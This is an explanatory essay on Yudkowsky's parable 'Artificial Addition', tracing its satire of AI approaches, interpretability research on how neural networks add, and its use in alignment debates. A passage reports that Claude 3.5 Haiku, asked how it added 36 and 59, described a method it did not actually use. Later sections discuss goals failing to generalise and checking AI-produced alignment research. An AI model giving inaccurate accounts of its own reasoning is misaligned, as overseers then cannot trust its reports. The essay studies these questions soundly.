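# Yudkowsky's "Artificial Addition": a parable about AI research without understanding

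## The story and the ideas about AI that it mocks

*Artificial Addition* is a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and theorist of artificial intelligence. He published it on 20 November 2007 on Overcoming Bias, a blog about common errors in human reasoning. The essay is a parable about an imaginary world where people can add numbers but have no idea how they do it. Their attempts to build adding machines go wrong in ways that resemble the history of AI research.

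The essay belongs to the Sequences, a series of posts that Yudkowsky wrote between 2006 and 2009 and that later moved to the website LessWrong. The series became an ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, in 2015. "Artificial Addition" is number 147 in the series, according to a list made that year by an online *Rationality Reading Group*. It is the fifth of ten essays in the part called *Fragile Purposes*, which is more about minds and goal-directed systems in general than about human psychology.

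In 2007, Yudkowsky worked outside academia as a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit he had co-founded in 2000, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wanted researchers to work out how intelligence works, then use that knowledge to build "Friendly AI", a machine that would reliably act for the good of humanity. He had proposed a design for one in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He thought that most people in the field had skipped the first step, understanding intelligence. In a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that by far the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it.

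### Adding machines without arithmetic

In the parable, people inherit the ability to count and add as an instinct. A shepherd looks at two flocks and knows the total but can't explain how, just as Aristotle couldn't explain how his own visual cortex worked. Nobody has written down the axioms of arithmetic. Philosophers who want to be rigorous write "Plus-Of(Seven, Six) = Thirteen", which restates a fact everyone knows and gives no method for finding other sums.

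Engineers build pocket calculators anyway. Each calculator contains a lookup table, a stored list of questions and answers that a team of experts has typed in by hand. The table covers starting values from zero to one hundred. If a user enters "two hundred plus two hundred", the machine displays "Error: Outrange". Other machines specialise in numbers between twenty and thirty, but nobody has produced an "Artificial General Arithmetician". The best experts expect to wait at least a century for a calculator that adds as well as a twelve-year-old. "Artificial General Arithmetician" plays on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a human's. The term AGI was then just coming into use, and *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007) is the title of a collection to which Yudkowsky contributed a chapter.

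Philosophers in this world disagree about what the calculators are doing. Many say the machines only simulate addition. Others answer that the label "thirty-seven" needs no internal structure to have a meaning. In their view, it has one because it refers to thirty-seven sheep in the world and because it stands in a network of relations to other numbers. The original post introduces both groups as "philosophers", which makes the passage confusing on a first reading. The book version calls the defenders of labels "some philosophers".

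The joke about labels refers to an actual way of building AI. From the 1950s to the 1980s, most researchers practised symbolic AI, later nicknamed GOFAI ("good old-fashioned AI"), in which they wrote symbols, facts and rules of inference by hand. A program might contain the symbols SOCRATES, HUMAN and MORTAL and a rule that all humans are mortal, and it would conclude that Socrates is mortal. In Lisp, the school's favourite programming language, each of these symbols is a token, a label that may have no internal structure for the program to use. (Today's language models use "tokens" in a different sense, for the pieces of text they process.) Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, pointed out that if all the tokens in such a network were given random new names, nobody could work out whether G0025 used to mean "hamburger" or "chair".

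The main rival school, connectionism, relied on neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour is determined by many numerical weights, which training adjusts, so no programmer writes the rules. Yudkowsky (1998) summed up the school in a mailing-list message, *Classical AI vs. connectionism*, as the idea that nobody can program intelligence explicitly. Minsky (1991), one of the founders of AI, had already observed in *Logical Versus Analogical or Symbolic Versus Connectionist or Neat Versus Scruffy* that some researchers hoped neural networks would quickly overtake symbol manipulation, while others thought symbols were the only workable approach. He sided with neither group.

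By 2007 neither school had come near general intelligence. Most researchers had turned to statistical methods for narrow tasks such as translation or spam filtering, and neural networks were out of fashion; their great successes, under the name of deep learning, began about five years later. The satire may therefore already have been out of date when it appeared. *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) attacked the same ideas without using a story, and a commenter objected that the research community had outgrown most of them some time ago. Yudkowsky agreed that much of AI had moved on, but replied that many of the people still trying to build general intelligence had not.

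### The twelve speakers

The parable centres on twelve anonymous voices, each with an opinion on why machines cannot yet add properly. Only one names a living thinker, the philosopher John Searle. Yudkowsky's other writings identify the targets of several more. His 2002 paper contains an earlier version of the parable, and the 2008 essay lists real proposals for building AI, many of which match the voices' opinions. Readers have to infer the remaining targets from the resemblance between the opinions and real views about AI.

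The opening speaker calls addition a "framing problem", because what "twenty-one plus" equals depends on whether "plus three" or "plus four" comes next. The speaker's remedy is to store enough arithmetical facts to cover common sense. Yudkowsky named the frame problem, an old difficulty in symbolic AI, and the "commonsense problem" as the originals of the joke. In the version of the frame problem he had in mind in 2002, a reasoning program seems to need knowledge of endlessly many special cases. The natural real-life counterpart of the remedy is Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984, whose staff wrote everyday facts into a database by hand. This is an inference, but a safe one, because *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* ridicules the plan to program a huge number of "common-sense facts" into a computer, and the commenter who thought the targets out of date brought up Cyc.

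The next speaker says that hiring experts to type in facts will never be enough, and that the machine should learn the relations between numbers as children do, by looking at sets of apples. Yudkowsky gives no source for this view, but it resembles Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion that programmers should simulate a child's mind and then educate it. A third speaker wants the machine to understand natural language so that it can collect sums from the Web. In the 2002 version, volunteers on the Internet collected them, much as volunteers had supplied facts since 1999 to Open Mind Common Sense, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A machine that reads the Web itself is closer to KnowItAll, a University of Washington program of the mid-2000s that extracted facts from web pages. The links to these two projects are inferences. All three speakers so far treat addition as a large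 stock of facts and disagree only about how to get the facts into the machine.

The fourth speaker loses patience with the others and at first sounds much like Yudkowsky, complaining that none of them knows what arithmetic is and that "we need a machine that can learn X" sounds like progress without being any. The speaker then concludes that the problem is probably too hard for humans ever to solve. The 2008 essay records a conversation in which a man told Yudkowsky the same about intelligence. Yudkowsky evidently accepted the diagnosis but not the conclusion that the problem is hopeless, a distinction that matters for the essay's second moral.

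The fifth proposal is that engineers should evolve arithmetic because nature produced it that way. It appears almost unchanged in the 2008 list, where its supporters call natural selection the only method known to have produced general intelligence. Yudkowsky conceded there that evolution would work in the end, although it might take a computer the size of the Moon. He conceded the same about copying the brain. So he accepted that some of the ideas he mocked could work. He objected to the habit of looking for ways to build intelligence without having to understand it.

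The sixth voice wants arithmetic to "emerge" from the bottom up, because complex systems are unpredictable. Yudkowsky reported in 2008 that half of his interviewers asked him whether intelligence would emerge from the Internet if it grew large enough, and he described connectionists as criticizing symbolic AI for not being "emergent" enough. The bottom-up idea may also refer to the robots that Rodney Brooks built at MIT from layers of simple reflexes, but this is a guess.

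The seventh speaker says the problem has always been a shortage of computing power. According to this speaker, calculators need lookup tables as large as the brain's trillions of synapses, and Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, will make these possible on 27 April 2031, between 4:00 and 4:30 in the morning. In the 2002 version, Yudkowsky had already given this argument to "hopeful futurists". He named nobody, but the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had both published forecasts based on this comparison between brains and chips.

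The next proposal is to scan every neuron of a human brain and simulate the circuits that do the adding. It is also on the 2008 list, and Robin Hanson, the economist who founded Overcoming Bias, seriously advocated the AI version on that blog. He thought brain emulation was a likely route to machine intelligence, and he debated the future of AI with Yudkowsky in a series of posts that the two later published as a book. The ninth speaker thinks scanning is unnecessary, because neural networks are already "just like the human brain" and people can train them without knowing how they work. Yudkowsky disputed the comparison with the brain in *Failure By Analogy*. In the 2008 conversation, the same man who called intelligence too hard to understand had praised neural networks because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky answered that one's ignorance of a mechanism cannot be what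 makes it work. Of the twelve speeches, this one has since become the biggest problem for the essay, because it fairly describes how today's leading AI systems came about.

The tenth speaker appeals to Gödel's theorem. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic in it leaves some arithmetical truths unprovable. The speaker concludes that no formal system can capture arithmetic at all, and that the brain must therefore use quantum physics to add two and two. This looks like a parody of the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who argued from Gödel's theorem in 1961 that minds are not machines, and of the physicist Roger Penrose, who later joined a similar argument to a quantum theory of the brain. The essay names neither man. The eleventh remark is that if human arithmetic were simple enough to reproduce in a computer, people could not count high enough to build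 computers. The essay gives no source for this remark, but it closely follows a quip that George Pugh, in a 1977 book, credited to his father, the physicist Emerson Pugh: if the brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it.

The last target is John Searle's Chinese Room, a 1980 thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese follows a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. The person's answers satisfy Chinese speakers outside the room, but the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. In the parable this becomes a "Chinese Calculator Experiment", in which translating the rules for adding twenty-one and sixteen into Chinese supposedly leaves no genuine addition. The joke works well against anyone who says that machines cannot really add, but it is weaker as a reply to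 Searle, who was talking about understanding. He could accept that a calculator gets every sum right and still deny that it knows what a number is.

### Two morals out of several

Yudkowsky mocks more than symbolic AI. The calculators, the structureless labels and the plan to store common sense belong to that school, but he gives as much space to its rivals, who trust in child-like learning, evolution, emergence or neural networks. Four of the twelve speakers (the one who gives up, the believer in quantum brains, the one who makes the quip and the follower of Searle) are pessimists about machine arithmetic. In Yudkowsky's view, none of the twelve tries to find the one thing that would make numbers stop being mysterious.

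Yudkowsky draws two morals. People should beware of believing statements they could not regenerate from their own knowledge. When they are confused about something basic, they should look for the missing insight instead of inventing clever ways to do without it. The calculators' stored sums illustrate the first moral, and the behaviour of the researchers and their critics illustrates the second.

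Yudkowsky adds that he has told the parable elsewhere with other morals, such as "levels of organization", the point of the 2002 version. At the higher level, a computer's processor takes two whole numbers and produces a third. At the lower level, each number is a row of 32 binary digits, and simple rules for combining digits produce the answer. A team that knew nothing of the lower level and tried to record every sum would need about 18 billion billion entries (2³² × 2³², or 2⁶⁴). Yudkowsky believed that symbolic AI had made the same mistake with concepts, by writing down the word and leaving out the machinery beneath it.

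In 2002 Yudkowsky also admitted that the comparison was partly unfair. He wrote that even if a lookup-table approach to arithmetic would lead to all these troubles, that does not prove that the same mistake caused the troubles of real AI. "Artificial Addition" (2007) drops this admission and claims instead that both morals can be drawn from the actual history of the field, so its argument depends on that history as well as on the story.

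## Stored answers and generated answers

The essay's first moral concerns the difference between a true statement and the process that produces it. When a calculator in the parable returns "thirty-seven" for "twenty-one plus sixteen", it is repeating a sum that an expert worked out earlier. *Artificial Addition* compares such machines to tape recorders and then applies the comparison to people. Someone hears a physicist say "Light is waves" and repeats the words whenever asked what light is made of. The answer sounds informed, but the speaker could not have worked it out and would have repeated a false one just as readily.

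Knowledge is regenerable if its holder could derive it again after losing it and extend it to new cases. Stored and regenerable knowledge are easy to confuse because they give the same answers to every question that has a stored answer, so only a question without one can tell them apart.

### The table and the adder

A table that stores the sum of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 100 has 101 × 101 = 10,201 entries. It has no entry for 200 + 200, and the machine cannot work out that sum from the other entries. The experts could extend the table to 200, but they would then have to type 40,401 entries in total, about four times as many.

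A real processor writes numbers in binary, where the columns from right to left are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and every digit is 0 or 1. It adds column by column, as children do on paper. In each column it has to consider only three digits: one from each number and a possible carry from the column to the right. That makes eight cases, and this is the complete list:

| First number's digit | Second number's digit | Carry in | Digit to write | Carry out |
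|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A circuit that follows these eight rows is a one-bit adder. To add 21 and 16, the processor starts from 10101 (16 + 4 + 1) and 10000. The four columns on the right need no carrying and give 0101. In the fifth column, 1 + 1 gives 0 and carries 1 into the sixth. The result, which nobody had stored, is 100101, or 32 + 4 + 1 = 37. A chain of 32 such adders, each passing its carry to the next, can add any of the 18 billion billion pairs of 32-bit numbers, with the last carry as a 33rd digit if needed.

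The adder also contains a lookup table, but it has only eight entries, which are about the digits within numbers. The same entries therefore apply in every column of every sum. This only works if numbers have parts, and in the parable the Lisp token for "thirty-seven" has none. A program can look the token up or check whether it matches another token, but it can't apply a rule about digits to it.

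### Deleting facts and changing names

Yudkowsky turned the parable's moral into a test in *Truly Part of You*, published the next day, 21 November 2007. He advised readers to ask whether they could regenerate any given belief if it disappeared from their minds. If someone deletes "Plus-Of(Seven, Six) = Thirteen" from one of the calculators, the fact stays lost until a human types it in again. Likewise, a person who has forgotten that light is waves has to go back to the physicist.

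The test gets harder as more knowledge is deleted. Yudkowsky thought he could prove Pythagoras's theorem again if he lost every proof of it. If he lost the theorem as well, he thought he could still calculate the longest side of a right triangle with shorter sides of 3 and 4, as long as someone told him it was possible. He left open whether he could have invented the idea of a mathematical proof.

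He also gave a practical reason for wanting to pass. A shepherd drops a pebble into a bucket for each sheep that leaves the fold and takes one out for each that returns. An apprentice who learned this only as a ritual will not know what to do after dropping in an extra pebble by accident. Someone who understands why the system works can repair and improve it.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott proposed an older test in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). He was criticising programs that represented an idea such as "happiness is a state of mind" by linking a token called HAPPINESS to one called STATE-OF-MIND. He suggested renaming STATE-OF-MIND as something like G1073 and seeing whether the system still looks impressive. Yudkowsky made the same point in 2002 with his remark about hamburgers and chairs. McDermott was just as suspicious of programmers who call a program's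 main loop "UNDERSTAND". *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts how the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell later borrowed his term for such names, "wishful mnemonics", to describe a common fallacy in thinking about AI.

Yudkowsky called the two tests similar in spirit, but they can give different results. Suppose someone replaces each number in the full addition table with its own random name, used consistently. A patient reader could still decode the table. Zero is the name that changes nothing when added, one is the only other name that is not the sum of two non-zero names, and the rest follow by adding one repeatedly. The table passes McDermott's test because it preserves the pattern of addition, but it fails Yudkowsky's because the calculator has no procedure for using that pattern to fill a gap.

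Failing the deletion test is not always a fault. A reader commenting on *Truly Part of You* noted that nobody can derive the word for "desk" in a foreign language, and that an English–Spanish dictionary can hardly be simpler than a huge lookup table. In *Seq Rerun Truly Part Of You*, a later discussion of the essay, another reader made the same point about a person's given name. Most people's knowledge of physics is also second-hand, and they are usually right to trust it. The moral is a sensible warning against mistaking such knowledge for understanding, but it would be a poor rule for deciding what to believe.

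A third reader, who memorised as little as possible and derived the rest, observed that knowledge packed so tightly soon becomes unrecoverable if pieces of it go missing. The binary adder has the same weakness. If an engineer deletes one of its eight rows, the adder cannot rederive it, and a vast number of sums come out wrong. Any process that generates answers has to start from something stored, so the useful question is how much it can derive from a small store.

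### How neural networks add

The distinction is harder to apply to neural networks, because the method they learn is hidden in their weights. Interpretability researchers, who try to find out which computations a trained network performs, have examined several networks that learned to add.

The clearest case is a very small network that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. It was a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, but with only one layer. Its task was addition modulo 113, in which numbers start again from zero after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest, which amounts to a deletion test with most of the table missing.

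The network soon got every training pair right and did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the pairs it had never seen rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". The network had found a way of adding by rotation:

1. It turns each number into an angle, which it represents by a sine and a cosine.
2. It combines the two angles with school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The result is the angle for the sum.
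3. It gives each possible answer a score, which is highest when the answer's angle matches the angle for the sum.

On one circle, several wrong answers would score almost as well as the right one, so the network uses five circles that turn at different rates. Only the right answer scores highest on all five. The network's errors increased sharply when the researchers removed any one of the five rates from its output, but its performance improved when they removed everything except those five.

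They could also follow the change during training. The network memorised answers for about 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, the rotation method developed alongside the memorised answers, with almost no visible effect on the test pairs. The memorised answers then faded, because the training procedure penalised large weights and the rotation method needed smaller ones. The network therefore contained both a lookup table and a procedure for adding for thousands of passes. The procedure was still limited to the numbers 0 to 112, because the network has no inputs for any others, so it could not be given 200 + 200 as a problem.

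Since *Progress measures for grokking*, research has moved on to other operations. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examined a one-layer transformer that had learned to multiply modulo 113, and found that it turns multiplication into addition using discrete logarithms, the modular equivalent of the logarithms in a slide rule. Earlier studies had suggested that such networks use a messier method for multiplication than for addition, but the apparent mess came from the mathematical tool those studies used.

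Large language models are trained on general text, not only on addition. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether four of them (two versions of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) had memorised sums or learned an algorithm. They gave a model a problem such as 226 − 68, replaced the activity of one component with its activity on a different problem, and measured how far the answer shifted. This narrowed the search to about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers, roughly 1.5% of the total.

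Most of these neurons follow simple rules of thumb. One becomes active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range more likely as an answer. Others respond when a number is even or falls within a certain range. No single rule can find 158, but enough of them together can make it the most likely answer. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons in the smaller Llama model to such a rule. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems.

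Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised sums. Their evidence that the heuristics affect the answers is good. Their claim that the heuristics have no deeper order is weaker, because they defined the types of heuristic by looking at patterns of activity, and they acknowledged that human categories may not match the model's.

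Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found more order in similar models. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1-8B got 98.0%. Each number enters these models as a single piece of text, so the input doesn't separate "37" into 3 and 7, as is also true of the calculators in the parable. However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could describe a number's representation inside the model as a position on a line together with positions on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They call this shape a helix. The circle that repeats every 10 numbers tracks the last digit, and the one that repeats every 2 tracks whether the number is even.

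Adding 21 and 16 shows how this could help. On the circle of ten, 21 sits at 1 and 16 sits at 6, so adding the rotations gives 7. On the circle of a hundred, the same operation gives 37. In GPT-J, the middle layers combine the two numbers into the helix for their sum, and later layers turn that helix into an answer. To check that the model uses this shape, the researchers replaced its internal representation of a number with a reconstruction from the line and circles. This restored most of the original's effect, far more than a reconstruction without circles did.

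The researchers could not find the exact step that combines the two rotations, and they said the method may be one of several working together. The helix also described less well how the models handle some other tasks, such as division. GPT-J got almost a fifth of the sums wrong, which is hard to reconcile with a clean algorithm.

The two accounts disagree less than their titles suggest, because both could be true of the same neuron. Nikankin and colleagues would describe a neuron that responds to even numbers as following a rule of thumb, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as responding to a position on a circle with period two. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclical concepts, which suggests that models use the method more widely.

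Each rule or circle in the language models serves many sums, so the models don't store one answer per question, but they aren't adders like the 32-bit chain either. Generating answers is a matter of degree. The table, with 10,201 entries for 10,201 sums, is at one end, and the adder, with eight rows for 18 billion billion sums, is at the other. The language models are somewhere in between, with stored pieces that apply widely but combine imperfectly. It is hard to say exactly where, because nobody withheld particular sums from their training text, as Nanda's team did with the small network.

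### Adding without knowing how

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found a similar mixture in one of them. Its paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, one path in the network estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out the last digit precisely, and the two combine to give 95. This method doesn't require carrying, because if the answer must end in 5 and the estimate is off by less than five, 95 is the only number that fits.

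Part of the last-digit path is a lookup table. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* identifies a pattern of activity that appears when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and favours answers ending in 5. This is a memorised fact, but it concerns parts of numbers, like a row of the binary adder, so it works for both 36 + 59 and 126 + 9. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, so this account is incomplete.

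When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it described the method taught in schools, in which 6 plus 9 makes 15 and the 1 carries to the next column. The method is correct, but the researchers found that the network had used a different one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic during training. If so, Claude generated the answer 95, while its explanation was closer to a stored answer.

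The shepherds in the parable also add correctly without knowing how they do it. A system's good explanation of its answers is therefore weak evidence of how it gets them, and a missing or mistaken explanation does not show that the system only repeats stored answers.

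## Working around a missing insight, and how to spot it in alignment research

The second moral of *Artificial Addition* is that researchers should not work around a basic confusion. Set out as an argument, it has four steps:

1. The difficulty comes from the researchers' own ignorance or confusion. Arithmetic is not mysterious in itself.
2. Some basic insight would remove the confusion, and people are able to acquire it. In the parable, it is that numbers have parts.
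3. Until someone acquires it, plans that work around it fail, for reasons their authors cannot foresee.
4. Researchers should therefore look for the insight directly.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that such plans fail. Yudkowsky argues that people who lack the insight don't know they need it. They can't see the obstacles, so their plan looks sound to them. He compares them to someone who shoots blindfolded at a distant target and insists that nobody can prove the next shot will miss. This is a fair warning, because "I see no reason why it wouldn't work" means little from someone who doesn't understand the subject. But he also says, "Until you know your idea will work, it won't," which is false as a general rule. Edward Jenner vaccinated people against smallpox in 1796, decades before anyone had a germ theory of disease.

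One reader, taking up the essay's image of an archer, commented that a random shot is more likely to hit the target than no shot. Another answered that general AI is a William Tell target, where a near miss could be very unfortunate. Trying things without understanding them can be a reasonable way to search when failed attempts do little harm, but not when one failure could be a catastrophe. The essay's moral is therefore more persuasive as advice about making AI safe than about making it work.

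Yudkowsky expected the direct search to be slow. It might take years of studying the problem from every angle, with no way to know when the insight would come. He thought that neither universities, with their pressure to publish, nor venture capitalists would pay for it.

Yudkowsky treats "It is emergent!" and "It is unknowable!" as the same mistake. People who call arithmetic emergent expect it to appear in a complex system without anyone understanding it, while those who call it unknowable expect that nobody will ever understand it. Both overlook the possibility that they are missing something they could learn. Either word can be justified when an explanation or proof supports it. Physicists can explain how temperature emerges from the motion of molecules, and Alan Turing proved that no program can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop.

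### The burglar alarm

Yudkowsky claimed that the history of AI supports the moral, but he described only one case, the graphical models that the computer scientist Judea Pearl presented in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988). They solved the problem of how to reason about cases like a burglar alarm. If the alarm goes off, there was probably a burglar, but if the owner then hears of a small earthquake nearby, there probably wasn't.

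Classical logic can't represent this change of mind, because a new premise never cancels a conclusion that follows from the old ones. Researchers therefore invented "non-monotonic" logics, which let a program withdraw conclusions. These needed constant repairs. For example, "earthquakes set off alarms" and "a ringing alarm suggests a burglar" are both sensible rules, but a program that chains them concludes that an earthquake suggests a burglar.

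A graphical model starts from what causes what. Burglary and earthquake each have an arrow pointing to the alarm, and the modeller supplies a probability for each cause and for the alarm under every combination of causes. The standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig gives burglary a probability of 0.1% and earthquake 0.2%, independently of each other. Over a million days, their figures work out as follows:

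| What happened | Days | Chance that the alarm rings | Days with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary and earthquake | 2 | 95% | 1.9 |
| Burglary only | 998 | 94% | 938.1 |
| Earthquake only | 1,998 | 29% | 579.4 |
| Neither | 997,002 | 0.1% | 997.0 |

The alarm rings on about 2,516 days, and there is a burglary on 940 of them, so the chance of a burglary given the alarm is about 37%. Once the owner knows about the earthquake, only the two earthquake rows matter. Those rows contain 581.3 alarm days, and there is a burglary on 1.9 of them, or about 0.3%.

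The drop, which researchers call "explaining away", follows from the ordinary laws of probability, so nobody had to write a separate rule that an earthquake makes a burglar a less likely explanation for the alarm. The model also captures a detail that a hand-written exception would probably miss. A ringing alarm is still slight evidence of a burglar, so the probability is 0.3%, about three times the original 0.1%. In larger problems, the arrows also greatly reduce storage. A complete table of probabilities for 30 yes-or-no variables needs more than a billion entries, while a network in which no variable has more than two direct causes needs at most 120.

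One commenter objected that graphical models had not clarified causation itself, and cited an example from the philosopher Peter Menzies. An assassin puts poison in the king's coffee, and a bodyguard responds by adding an antidote. Each substance is deadly alone, but together they are harmless, so the king survives. According to the commenter, a definition of causation by Pearl and Joseph Halpern implies that the poison caused the king to survive, because he would have died if the antidote were in the coffee without the poison.

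The reply was that the bodyguard acts only because the assassin does. Without the poison there would be no antidote, and the king would still live, so the poison didn't save him. This is the natural way to read the story, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, which was about a definition that lets us hold the bodyguard's action fixed. The objection doesn't affect the alarm calculation, which needs no definition of "cause". But it does suggest, as the commenter believed, that an insight can be indispensable and still leave related questions unanswered. The commenter also called graphical models the biggest advance in thinking about causality since the philosopher David Lewis's work on counterfactuals.

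Pearl's success is good evidence that missing insights exist and that a growing number of fixes can be a sign of one, but it doesn't show that every hard problem depends on a missing insight. Yudkowsky chose the case knowing how it had turned out, and he didn't count the problems that people solved piecemeal. The case was also favourable because everyone already agreed on the right answer to the alarm story and could check a proposed solution against it, while nobody has a comparable answer for intelligence as a whole.

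### Three questions for a research plan

Yudkowsky gave no procedure for telling an evasive plan from a serious one. The following questions are a reconstruction from his argument:

- If the key word in the plan were a blank, which steps would still work?
- What would the authors expect to see if they were wrong?
- Do the authors name the confusion that their work would remove?

The question about the blank applies McDermott's renaming test to plans instead of programs. One speaker in the parable wants a machine that understands natural language so that it can collect sums from the Web. Without the word "understands", the plan describes only a machine that downloads web pages. Pearl's method passes the test because someone who has never heard the phrase "explaining away" can still get 0.3% from the table. The question about being wrong is for the blindfolded archer, who treats the lack of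 a disproof as encouragement. The last question identifies people who say "emergent" or "unknowable" and explain no further.

### The moral in alignment research

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend. Writers on alignment have used Yudkowsky's reasoning more often than they have cited the essay. *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* (Salamon, 2016) does link to it. Anna Salamon led the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that taught reasoning skills, and announced in the post that it would concentrate on people working on AI safety. She thought the field was held back less by a shortage of supporters than by the quality of its thinking. She was also wary of any "spreadable viewpoint" that people pass on without its derivation, and this concern is the essay's first moral. She came close to the second when she wrote that safe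 AI is a research problem and that nobody yet has opinions others could copy to solve it.

The second moral is central to the research programme of Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, although Nate Soares (2018), who then ran it, illustrated the moral with a different parable in *2018 Update*. In that parable, Yudkowsky's "The Rocket Alignment Problem", people try to reach the Moon before they have calculus or Newton's mechanics. Soares called the institute's aim "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. He gave the example of wondering, at ten, how eight plus infinity could still be infinity. The best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused, but by twenty Soares understood it because later mathematicians had worked out better concepts that he could learn.

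Soares thought that words such as "optimization" and "aiming" were still in the state that "infinity" was in then, but he did not think people needed to clear them up to build general AI. Evolution had produced human intelligence without any understanding of intelligence, and he expected that researchers could get there by trial and error too. He worried that the resulting system would be powerful but have different goals from the ones they had trained it for, just as humans use birth control although evolution selected them for having children. In the 2007 essay, Yudkowsky had said that plans without the insight would fail to produce a working machine, whereas Soares said that they might produce one nobody could direct.

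In 2022 Soares applied the same standard to other people's work in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, though he didn't cite "Artificial Addition". He sorted plans into those that attack the central problem and those that "route around" it or assume it away. The central problem, for him, was the "sharp left turn", which he had described shortly before in *A central AI alignment problem*. He predicted that AI systems would at some point become very capable in areas far from their training, but that their good behaviour would not carry over to those areas.

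His response to a proposal to train AI systems to be truthful resembles the question about the blank. He asked what makes truthfulness more likely than any other desirable property to survive the sharp left turn. He then considered a simpler target, an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. He argued that nobody knows how to make a highly capable system keep pursuing even that goal, and that truth is much harder to define than diamond. The proposal therefore describes what a solution would achieve but not how to achieve it.

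Soares was more generous to John Wentworth's work on "natural abstractions", the idea that the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so people might be able to identify the concepts inside an alien mind. He doubted the work would succeed but thought that success would remove a large part of the problem. He had nothing against some people trying to work around the problem, but he objected that almost everyone was doing so.

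The survey has obvious weaknesses as evidence. Soares wrote most of it as conversations with imaginary versions of the researchers, and he admitted that he had probably misrepresented some of them. One of the researchers behind the truthfulness proposal replied that it was never meant to solve the central problem. Others replied that they thought a sharp left turn was unlikely. If they are right, they were not evading anything, so people have to agree on which part of the problem is hard before they can judge who is avoiding it.

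Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to a wider public in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that AI researchers set out to discover the principles of intelligence, made slow progress and switched to growing systems they don't understand, much as a gardener can grow a plant without knowing about DNA. The chapter on how companies approach alignment is titled "An Alchemy, Not a Science". Its argument resembles that of "Artificial Addition", with alchemists in the role of the arithmeticians. A review in Lawfare called the book's central thesis unproven, partly because nobody has settled how hard alignment is. Alchemists couldn't turn lead into gold because that takes nuclear physics, which nobody had yet. The comparison holds only if alignment also depends on a science that nobody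 has yet, which is still in dispute.

### Letting AI systems do the research

A popular proposal is to have AI systems do much of the alignment research. Developers would train systems that are good enough to do the work but not too dangerous to supervise. They would then check what the systems produce and use the results to align stronger systems.

Much of this plan still works with "alignment research" blanked out. Developers can run many copies of a capable system, give them experiments to do and measure the results. It's less clear that they could check the answers. A team that can't say what a solution to alignment would look like may not recognise one, or may accept a persuasive mistake. The plan also doesn't name a particular confusion to resolve, because it leaves that to the AIs. But it differs somewhat from the schemes in the parable, because an AI doing research might find the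 missing insight, whereas a lookup table could never have discovered binary addition.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave one of the best answers to the problem of checking in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He separates experimental work, which people can evaluate much as they evaluate other science, from conceptual work, where they have less to check against. He suggests automating the experimental work first, then using what it teaches about oversight and AI behavior to decide how far to trust AI systems with the conceptual work. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu give a more general reason for optimism in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They expect a long period in which AI systems are neither harmless nor able to defeat humanity, so developers would have time to notice and correct problems.

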